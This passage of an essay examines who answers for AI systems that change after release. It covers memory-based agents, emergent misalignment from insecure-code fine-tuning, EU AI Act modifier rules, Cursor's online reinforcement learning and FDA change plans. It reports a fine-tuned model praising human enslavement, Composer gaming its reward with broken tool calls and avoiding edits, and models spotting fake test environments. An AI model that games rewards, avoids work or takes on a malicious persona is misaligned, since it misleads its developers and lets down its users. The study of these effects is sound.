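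When a simulated user praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers to the questions rose from 49% in the first round to 78% in the third. Without that feedback, the rate in the third round was 59%. The feedback reached the model only through its store, so this part of the experiment is the closest to Matthias's idea of a machine that its users shape.

A readable store also made some correction possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 19% of the first-round questions when it had a tool for correcting entries and could search the web, compared with 27% when it had no memory. The web search may account for much of the improvement.

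### When a frozen model is an online learner

Matthias's definition of machine learning doesn't depend on where a machine keeps the rules it changes, so we have to look at the whole system the operator runs, including the model, its store, and the software that reads and writes the store. If experience changes how that system responds to the same request, the system is an online learner even though its model is frozen.

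We can put this as a comparison. Take one request x, and compare the range of likely responses on the first day with the range at a later time t:

f(W, M₀, x) and f(W, Mₜ, x)

W is the same in both. If the two differ in a way that matters, and the system's own operation turned M₀ into Mₜ, the system has learned in use. Comparing the first and fourth attempts at the banking tasks is a rough version of this test.

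Some memories pass this test only in a trivial way. An agent that stores a customer's birthday will send a card on the right day and otherwise behave as before. A soul file that only the operator can edit is just a long instruction. If a person has to approve every new entry, that person has made a choice that others can question, much as OpenAI's staff did when they trained on users' ratings.

One objection is that the model hasn't learned anything. Its weights are the ones its developer released, the memory is only more input, and the developer could in principle have tested it with that input. This is true of the model, but the same reasoning would turn Matthias's elevator into a frozen machine, since its updating rule never changes either. If hₜ stands for everything a machine has been through so far, we can describe both the elevator and the agent as

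yₜ ~ F(hₜ, xₜ)

where F was already settled on the day of installation. If a fixed F were enough to make a machine frozen, no machine with a fixed learning method would ever count as a learner. Control depends on whether people can know the history and its effects, and neither the elevator company nor the model's developer knows the history in advance.

Memory in a separate store gives people more control than Matthias expected. The operator can restore the original model at once by emptying the store. People can also search the store for the entry that caused some harm, or edit one line and see what changes. So a frozen model with memory can be an online learner in the full sense, but its operator has fewer excuses than the elevator company had.

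Tests with an empty memory store can be misleading, so a company that sells a model and a memory together should test them together, with the store filled by realistic use. If the company sells only the model, whoever adds the memory has built a different system and should test that system.

The customer-service agent's behaviour at round 60 suggests that one test before release isn't enough for a system that keeps changing. MJ Rathbun's operator could have kept a few test scenarios, including one where a maintainer rejects the agent's code, and run them offline whenever the soul file changed.

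## A frozen model retrained by someone else: the insecure-code experiment

MJ Rathbun's operator could change the agent's behaviour with a page of text, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and the person who does it is often a customer or a stranger rather than the model's developer. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The retrained model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. Nature published the experiment in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

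A model is misaligned when it pursues or promotes aims its developer did not want. Betley and colleagues called their result emergent misalignment because the narrow training examples contained none of the broader behaviour.

### The experiment and its controls

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code. Nature Asia's Japanese news summary reports that the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

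The 20% figure makes the effect look larger than it usually is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. The other dataset kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests to explain that it was for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. It therefore mattered that the assistant was slipping flaws into its answers for people who hadn't asked for them, since the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the broad misalignment.

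A software firm that trained a model on this data would have expected bad code and probably nothing else. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), AI safety experts also failed to predict the result in a survey registered before the experiments. Researchers at OpenAI, which built GPT-4o, called the effect surprising.

### Why a narrow change spread

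Wang and colleagues think the model learned to play a character. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning then rewards it for hiding flaws in code, it can hide them more often by imitating someone who would do so on purpose. Such a person would probably give nasty answers on other subjects too.

An example with invented numbers shows why the security course made such a difference. Suppose the odds that the writer of an answer is malicious start at 1 to 1,000. A malicious programmer leaves a flaw in 80% of answers and an ordinary one in 5%, so each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16. After three flawed answers, the odds are 4,096 to 1,000, or about four to one. But if the user asked for flawed code to show a class, an ordinary programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds would stay at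 1 to 1,000. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation explicitly, and it needs far more than three examples, but it may push the model in the same direction.

There is good experimental evidence for some version of this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate patterns. They found ten patterns, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned versions made such answers rarer.

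*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar test during training. Blocking a small group of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

The full explanation is still in dispute. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the patterns with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment, although those for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play got stronger in every model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) treats why the effects of narrow training spread so widely as an open question.

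If the character explanation is broadly right, the developer had already released a model with the malicious character in it, and the third party only brought it out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so there was something for the developer to find. But being able to write like a villain is hardly a fault in a model, since helping with a crime novel requires it. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer checked how easily a little bad training could make the malicious character the model's default.

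### How often it happens and how to undo it

Few companies would collect thousands of sabotaged programs by accident. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but for health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. They warn that smaller shares might also be enough. A company could plausibly end up with a dataset of health advice that is one-quarter wrong, particularly if someone copied it from an internet forum.

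They also wrote datasets of bad advice on eight subjects, including law, personal finance and car maintenance. All of them produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss it.

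Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect of insecure code less general. They fine-tuned each of 12 open models twice, and only two models became misaligned both times. Both were large, with more than 200 billion parameters (roughly, weights). However, Wang and colleagues cite other experiments in which a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any broader harm. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided the misalignment. The researchers couldn't do this with GPT-4o because they had no access to its intermediate versions, so they made each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed about three-quarters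 of the misalignment.

Repairing a model afterwards also takes little data. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some of the bad behaviour remained slightly above its level before the model became misaligned.

None of this helps unless somebody notices the problem, and a firm that tests its new coding model only on code will miss it. If each answer to a general question has a 6% chance of being misaligned, 50 such questions have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) of producing at least one misaligned answer. The test would take only an afternoon, even though the questions need to cover different subjects because Zhang and colleagues found that the effect varied widely between questions.

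### On the developer's computers or on a downloaded copy

GPT-4o's weights are private, so anyone who wants to fine-tune it has to send their training examples to OpenAI. OpenAI runs the training and hosts the fine-tuned model, so it can screen the examples, test the model and refuse to run it.

Wang and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately poison a model through a developer's fine-tuning service, using incorrect data that looks innocent enough to pass screening. They also found that the toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. The developer could use this increase as an early warning, but its customers couldn't, since they have no access to the model's internal activity.

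Betley and colleagues saw the same effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud publishes that model's weights for download. Someone who retrains a downloaded copy doesn't have to tell Alibaba or send it anything. If Alibaba later releases a more resistant version, only people who download it will benefit.

Fine-tuning replaces one fixed set of weights with another, so the model is frozen before and after, and it hasn't learned while in use. But the original developer has lost more control than Matthias's elevator company, which could send a technician to switch the elevator off. Freezing the weights keeps the developer's knowledge accurate only for copies that nobody retrains, and the developer of an open model doesn't know which copies those are.

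Some people retrain open models on a third company's computers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in two OpenAI models and two large Qwen models. The researchers tuned the OpenAI models through OpenAI's own service and the Qwen models through Tinker, another company's service. A company like that could screen the data even though it did not make the model, but a user could avoid the screening by renting ordinary computers instead.

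### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops and releases it, to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to things like public health or security. The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model takes on these duties.

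In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines to fill this gap. According to the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it looks at compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original training

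If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount, so it does not become a provider.

A modifier often cannot find out or estimate how much compute the developer used. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold in this example would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the fine-tune would still be thousands of times too small to reach it.

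A modifier who passes the threshold has duties that mostly concern the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks of the new version. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

The rule appears to be unchanged. Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists no change to the rule. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission still treats modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose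 AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office, in a newer set of answers, also considers who has operational control over the resulting system.

A footnote in the 2025 guidelines already hinted at this. The Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding who has modified a model, and it gives fine-tuning through a developer's service as an example. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o might therefore not count as the modifier, and the Commission would treat the change as OpenAI's own.

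### Does compute track control?

The insecure-code dataset was much smaller than the fine-tune in the example. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters and each of the 6,000 examples is 300 tokens long. One pass through the data then takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6,000 × 300) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

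| Training | Operations | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 × 10²⁵ | All of it |
| One-third threshold | 10²⁵ | 1/3 |
| Fine-tune in the example | 10²¹ | 1/30,000 |
| 6,000 insecure-code examples | About 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 1/14,000,000 |

To reach the threshold, somebody would need about 28 billion examples of this length. Betley and colleagues changed the model's character with 6,000.

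The Commission set the threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That is sensible for large modifications, but Betley and colleagues made a tiny one, and OpenAI didn't foresee its result either. The effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on what the examples teach, as the security-course control showed. Its training set contained the same vulnerable code as the insecure-code set and must have needed nearly the same compute.

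Small changes can also greatly affect what a model can do. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

In the Commission's defence, compute is fairly easy to measure, and thousands of firms fine-tune models harmlessly every year, so making them all do a provider's paperwork would be pointless. A coding assistant that insults its users is also far from a systemic risk. The rule decides who has certain regulatory duties, and the Commission never offered it as a test of blame. It would be a very poor test of blame, because a firm can control every example in a dataset and make the model dangerous while remaining millions of times below the threshold.

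Another part of the AI Act depends more on what the modifier chose to do. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by giving an existing system a new purpose. If it uses a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of that tool even if it changes none of the model's weights. These rules apply to recruitment only from December 2027. They probably would not cover a firm that retrained a coding assistant and kept using it for code, because the assistant's purpose would not have changed. Product liability law has a separate test for those who modify a product.

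### Responsibility for the relevant choice

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control*, on his blog dri.es, that people should be responsible for the decisions they controlled. Model developers should answer for training, testing and release, product builders for what the system can reach and do, and users for deliberate misuse. He thinks several people can be responsible for the same harm if each had a separate chance to prevent it. He compares this to alcohol laws. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer is liable if the customer later hurts someone, and the customer is responsible too.

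This suits the insecure-code case much better than counting operations. The firm that fine-tuned the model chose the examples, decided when to stop, and released the result to users. If it used OpenAI's service, OpenAI chose what to screen and which models to run. If it used a downloaded copy, the original developer's last relevant choice was to publish the weights. Buytaert accepts that publication is effectively irreversible, but he would block it only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and a ban would substantially reduce the danger.

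However, Matthias required knowledge as well as choice. In early 2025, a firm could control every step of its fine-tuning without knowing that training on insecure code would produce a model that praised enslaving humans.

Goemans and colleagues raise a related difficulty for the developer's share. Developers mostly manage risk by testing a model before release. They learn less from those tests when a growing part of what the model can do comes from things people add later, such as fine-tuning for a narrow use, software tools, longer reasoning time or restricted data. Even a developer who tests carefully can therefore know little about what others will build. In one example Goemans and colleagues give, a model with only four billion parameters matched some larger reasoning models after researchers found a better way to use extra computing time.

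They consider the objection that additions work only as well as the underlying model allows. Many of the most impressive results came from the best models, so the developer's decision to release still matters a great deal. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities by adding to them. They want testing before release to continue, along with monitoring after release and more responsibility for companies that build powerful systems on top of models. Google DeepMind would benefit if other companies shared this responsibility, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

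Their paper is about what models can do, whereas Betley and colleagues changed how a model behaved without making it more capable. The argument applies at least as well to behaviour. A developer's tests cover only the weights it released, so the firm that creates a new version has the best opportunity to test it. If the firm downloaded the model, the original developer cannot test the new version unless the firm shares it.

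Before publishing an open model, the developer can still test it by fine-tuning it on bad data. The developer can't try every dataset that strangers might use, but can try insecure code and bad medical advice, now that researchers have published the results, and warn people who download the model.

The first firm to encounter this effect could reasonably have claimed that nobody was to blame for the malicious answers, though it would still have been responsible for the insecure code. That claim became much weaker once the experiment was public. By the end of 2026, a firm is careless if it retrains a model and releases it without asking it a few dozen questions unrelated to the retraining, even if it can't predict which ones the model will answer badly.

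## Models retrained from live use: Cursor's coding assistant

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, retrained two of its models on the reactions of the programmers using them. It released the new versions within hours, then retrained those on the next batch of reactions. A company that fine-tunes a model only once can instead spend weeks testing the result before anyone uses it.

One of the models, Tab, guesses what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and she accepts by pressing the Tab key. The other, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Cursor described Tab's training in September 2025 and Composer's in March 2026. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*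 that the product had been renamed Grok Build. SpaceX may have changed or stopped the training since Cursor described it.

### How Tab learned to hold back

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Often the programmer's next action is impossible to predict, and a wrong suggestion distracts her. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor preferred to train the model itself not to make bad suggestions.

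They did this with reinforcement learning. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 20% chance has an expected reward of −0.05. A model trained on this reward should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

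The training then adjusts the weights, written here as θ, roughly like this:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that suggestion, R is the reward, and α is a small number that sets the step size. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make the suggestion more likely. A positive reward moves them in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite one. Cursor averages this over many users, and nobody has to decide which suggestions were good.

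The method works only with reactions to the version being trained, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. Cursor therefore kept the loop fast, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, a version in use for two hours handled about 33 million.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab had mostly learned which ones to leave out. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

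### Composer's five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for the agent, which produced a new version as often as every five hours:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.
2. The editor records how users respond to what Composer does.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns them into rewards.
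4. The training program calculates a change to all the model's weights.
5. Cursor tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the loop starts again.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, and Cursor does too. But simulating a computer is much easier than simulating a programmer, who may give vague instructions or change her mind. Training on live use removes the need to simulate the programmer.

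Cursor measured the gains by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and the first two probably measure much the same reactions that the training rewarded. They are decent evidence that the loop changed Composer as Cursor intended, but weaker evidence that the code got better, because a programmer may keep a faulty edit for weeks before noticing the fault.

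Most of Composer's abilities seem to come from ordinary training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, another company's open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Two months later, in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor again credited larger-scale training and more complex simulated environments. The live loop made small, frequent changes to these named releases.

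Models can also learn from live use more slowly. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with their code (So, 2026, *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*). This resembles OpenAI's use of ratings to train GPT-4o, in which users influence the model through one large update.

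### What Composer learned by mistake

The live training twice taught Composer behavior that Cursor did not want. Composer often has to call a tool, such as to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer therefore received a bad reward for failing a task unless it had made an invalid call.

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training therefore favoured broken calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

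The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it was not penalized for code it had not written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions are useful, but however many Composer asked, asking more still improved its reward. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate drops steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

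Tab's reward had the same feature, since showing nothing earned 0. This produced the restraint Cursor wanted in Tab but an agent that avoided work in Composer. The users had done nothing odd in either case. The cause was a scoring rule that Cursor's staff had written and could find and rewrite. Like Anthropic with Mythos 5, Cursor has no outside cause to blame, although its staff hadn't foreseen what the rule would do.

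Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so an exploit annoys them, and their annoyance alerts developers to the problem.

That is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. It doesn't hold for a security hole in a program that otherwise works, because the user will keep the code. GPT-4o's flattery wasn't caught for a similar reason. Worse, the insecure-code experiment suggests that rewarding hidden flaws could affect a model's behaviour well beyond code. There is no evidence that this happened to Composer, and Cursor's users presumably kept much less code with security holes than that experiment used.

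### A learner whose updates pass through its developer

Write Wₖ for the weights of version k and Dₖ for users' reactions to it. The loop is then

Wₖ₊₁ = Train(Wₖ, Dₖ) if the result passes the tests, and otherwise Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ

Each version is a frozen model during its few hours of use, but over a week the product changes in response to its users. Matthias wrote that reinforcement learning removes the line between training and application, and for Cursor's users it largely did. By using the assistant they also helped train it, and some of the poor suggestions they saw were mistakes that reinforcement learning requires.

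His definition also required that the machine change its rules by itself, and Composer fits this part less well. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, separates the power to carry out a decision from the authority to change how a system makes it. Composer decides which line of code to edit, but Cursor decides whether new weights replace the old ones. Tan also treats producing a revision and approving it for use as separate decisions. Users' reactions and the training program produce Composer's revisions, and Cursor approves them.

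How much this adds to Cursor's control depends on whether a person looks at the results at step six. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor deploys a version if the results are good, but they don't specify who or what checks them. If software alone applies the pass mark, nobody has made a decision about that particular version. An elevator that tested each of its own updates before using it would be in much the same position, and would clearly still be an online learner.

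But the people running the loop chose the reward, the tests, the pass mark and the interval between releases, and they can stop the loop or restore an older version. A developer who releases every five hours has chosen to know less about each version than one who releases twice a year, so she can't fairly use that ignorance as an excuse. She can say that the mistakes did little harm. This is a good answer for Tab, because an unwanted suggestion wastes only a second or two of a programmer's time, but a worse one for an agent that runs commands on the programmer's computer.

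### What a few hours of tests can establish

Even with a short interval between versions, Cursor can run many tests by renting more computers, perhaps ten thousand tasks in an hour. But those tests can't make a slow harm appear sooner. If Cursor released a version every five hours and an attacker found a security hole three weeks after Composer wrote it, Cursor would by then have released about 100 newer versions. UK AISI needed roughly three months to investigate Mythos 5's attack, long enough for more than 400 versions at that rate.

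Small declines are another problem, because a developer who compares each version only with the previous one has chosen a test that can miss them. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 tasks, where each version passes about 60%, chance alone can make two equally good versions differ by about four points. If every version is really 0.2 points worse than the last, comparing consecutive versions won't reveal it, yet after a week and 34 versions the loss is almost seven points. Cursor could catch this by also comparing each new version with a fixed one from a month earlier, which would take little extra work.

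Tests before release have another weakness, also seen with Mythos 5's successors. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the simulated computers must be as realistic as possible because the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment. Measurements from live use avoid this problem, and the loop supplies them in enormous numbers. Cursor therefore knows much more about things its users react to within an hour or so than about anything else.

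Reverting to an earlier version is easy when a fault appears suddenly. If the fault built up over 34 versions, someone has to choose how far back to go, and the company must have kept the earlier versions. A model the size of Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so saving a new version every five hours would take less than two petabytes a year, which a company worth $60 billion can afford. An investigator could then rerun the exact version involved in an accident, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

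The operator is worse off, because a software firm that tests Composer on Monday morning may be using its fifth successor by Tuesday, and the firm's own staff have helped to train it. Each firm's influence is tiny while Cursor pools all users' reactions. But Jackson and colleagues were exploring the idea of tailoring Composer to particular organisations. If Cursor did this, each firm's habits, good or bad, would shape its own model. With 500 such firms and an update to each model every five hours, Cursor would have about 2,400 new versions a day to check.

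### Learning without waiting for the developer

Some researchers think people should have less say over each update. In *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe the usual approach, in which the developer retrains a system once its performance falls below a level that human experts have set. Performance jumps and then starts to fall again, in a sawtooth pattern. The researchers prefer a system with its own update rule, which determines when and how the system changes without human intervention.

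They cite Tab as a success for continual learning. But Cursor's engineers set the update schedule and released each version, so Tab is an awkward example of a system in charge of its own updates. It looks more like ordinary retraining done extremely fast.

Behdin and colleagues make a strong case against fixed models. A recommendation system changes the tastes it is trying to predict. Hardware wears out, laws and goals change, and situations arise that no training data covered. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a controller with fixed rules eventually fails, while one that keeps learning keeps working. Tan gives an example from working software. Database indexes that use machine learning perform very well on unchanging data, but they get worse or need expensive retraining as people add records. Diagnostic software can also lose accuracy when patients or scanners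 change. Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems never need to learn again, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly.

All of this counts against leaving a model unchanged for years, but much less against having a developer retrain it and test each version. Behdin and colleagues address the objection that fixed systems are safer because people can test them thoroughly. They reply that such systems either degrade dangerously or need human intervention, which has its own risks. But human intervention also lets somebody learn what is about to change and refuse it. Removing it may improve performance, but it also removes the best evidence that anyone had control.

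They also advise companies to monitor learning systems constantly and keep a fallback ready, which would help people stay in control. But they suggest treating a model's saved states as one evolving thing rather than as separate versions, which would make it harder to establish what the model was like at the time of an accident. Their whole argument also assumes a reward that people can trust. They list users' acceptance of suggestions as a reliable reward, but Composer's broken tool calls show how easily a reward built from live use can go wrong.

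At least one system with its own update rule has gone into service. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that assigns drivers to passengers and keeps updating its estimates from the results. This was about four years before Tab, which RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls the first production service that online reinforcement learning successfully improved. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft's algorithm let drivers complete millions more rides and brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

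Lyft's algorithm closely resembles Matthias's elevator. It sends vehicles to waiting people, each assignment changes where the vehicles are for the next one, and nobody approves the individual updates. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing it everywhere, they switched back and forth between algorithms in the live service and compared the results. This tested the learning method, but the engineers couldn't use it to predict what the algorithm would have learned by a given day. Lyft could accept less control over the details because it runs the service centrally and can return to a fixed method, and because a bad assignment usually means a longer wait.

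### Robots out of contact

The rover is a harder case because nobody could reach it in time. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) propose robots that learn on their own hardware, without a connection or a person to label their experiences. The robots are meant for collapsed buildings, mines, battlefields and Mars.

The robot leaves the laboratory with frozen networks for perceiving, planning and moving, and a store of skills learned from a few demonstrations. Each record in the store links a movement to the kind of scene it suits. In the field, the robot retrieves the closest record and adapts the movement to the current scene. If the situation was slightly unfamiliar and the planning network classifies the attempt as a success, the robot saves it as a new record. The weights never change. Like MJ Rathbun, the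 robot is a frozen model that learns through a memory, but people may not be able to read the robot's memory until it returns.

Singh and colleagues tested the design on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle. On a series of varied tasks, saving new records raised the success rate from 74.0% to 87.9%. In simulation, learning new tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. These results come from experiments rather than robots in service, and several of the researchers work for Skylark Labs, the company developing the system.

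The robot is easier to answer for because its design limits how it can change. It can extend skills it already has, such as picking up a familiar object from farther away, but it can't acquire an entirely new kind of skill, and the store has a fixed size. So the developer knows roughly what sort of thing can change. OpenClaw's developers had less idea, because a file let an agent rewrite its own character.

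Even so, the rover's accident could happen to this robot. Suppose it carries a heavy load across a cracked floor. Because the floor happens to hold, the robot saves the attempt as a success, and it later carries a similar load across a similar floor with people underneath. The developer could use the rover programmer's defence that the record came from the field, but the developer decided that one success was enough to save a record.

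The operator could have someone check the records before the robot uses them, as the rover's planners could. Based on these tests, the robot would then fail about 14 more times in every 100 attempts while it was out of contact, which may be too many when it is searching for survivors. If the operator lets it learn unsupervised, she does so knowing that no one will check what it learns, even though she doesn't know what that will be.

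## Medical software: fixed versions and pre-approved changes

Cursor could replace its coding assistant every few hours without outside approval, but a company that sells diagnostic software to American hospitals usually can't, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before making significant changes. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices in this way, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

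### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. MedDeviceGuide, a consultant's guide for manufacturers, explains that a locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and doesn't change after release. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour in response to data it receives in use, so it is an online learner.

"Locked" is a stricter term than "frozen". A chatbot with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, so it would fail the first half of the definition. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. But in March 2026 it gave a generative AI app for patients "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review.

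FDA's rules could allow a device that learns by itself. At a January 2025 webinar, published as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an official confirmed that manufacturers can seek advance approval for changes that software makes automatically, but he gave no example of an authorised device that works this way. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, wrote that regulators had so far approved only locked systems. The Congressional Research Service mentions no exception in its June 2026 overview, but MedDeviceGuide says only that most authorised devices are locked. It is therefore unclear whether FDA has ever authorised a device that learns by itself, but there are unlikely to be many.

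### How a change plan works

In 2022 Congress authorised FDA to approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan is optional, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that it have three parts:

1. A description of each change the manufacturer intends to make.
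2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the release of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a change is on the list and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new application.

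Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes the plan for SleepStageML, a program that labels sleep stages in recordings of brain activity. FDA cleared the program in December 2023. The plan lets the manufacturer, Beacon Biosignals, change the machine learning model, the processing steps before and after it, and the check on signal quality.

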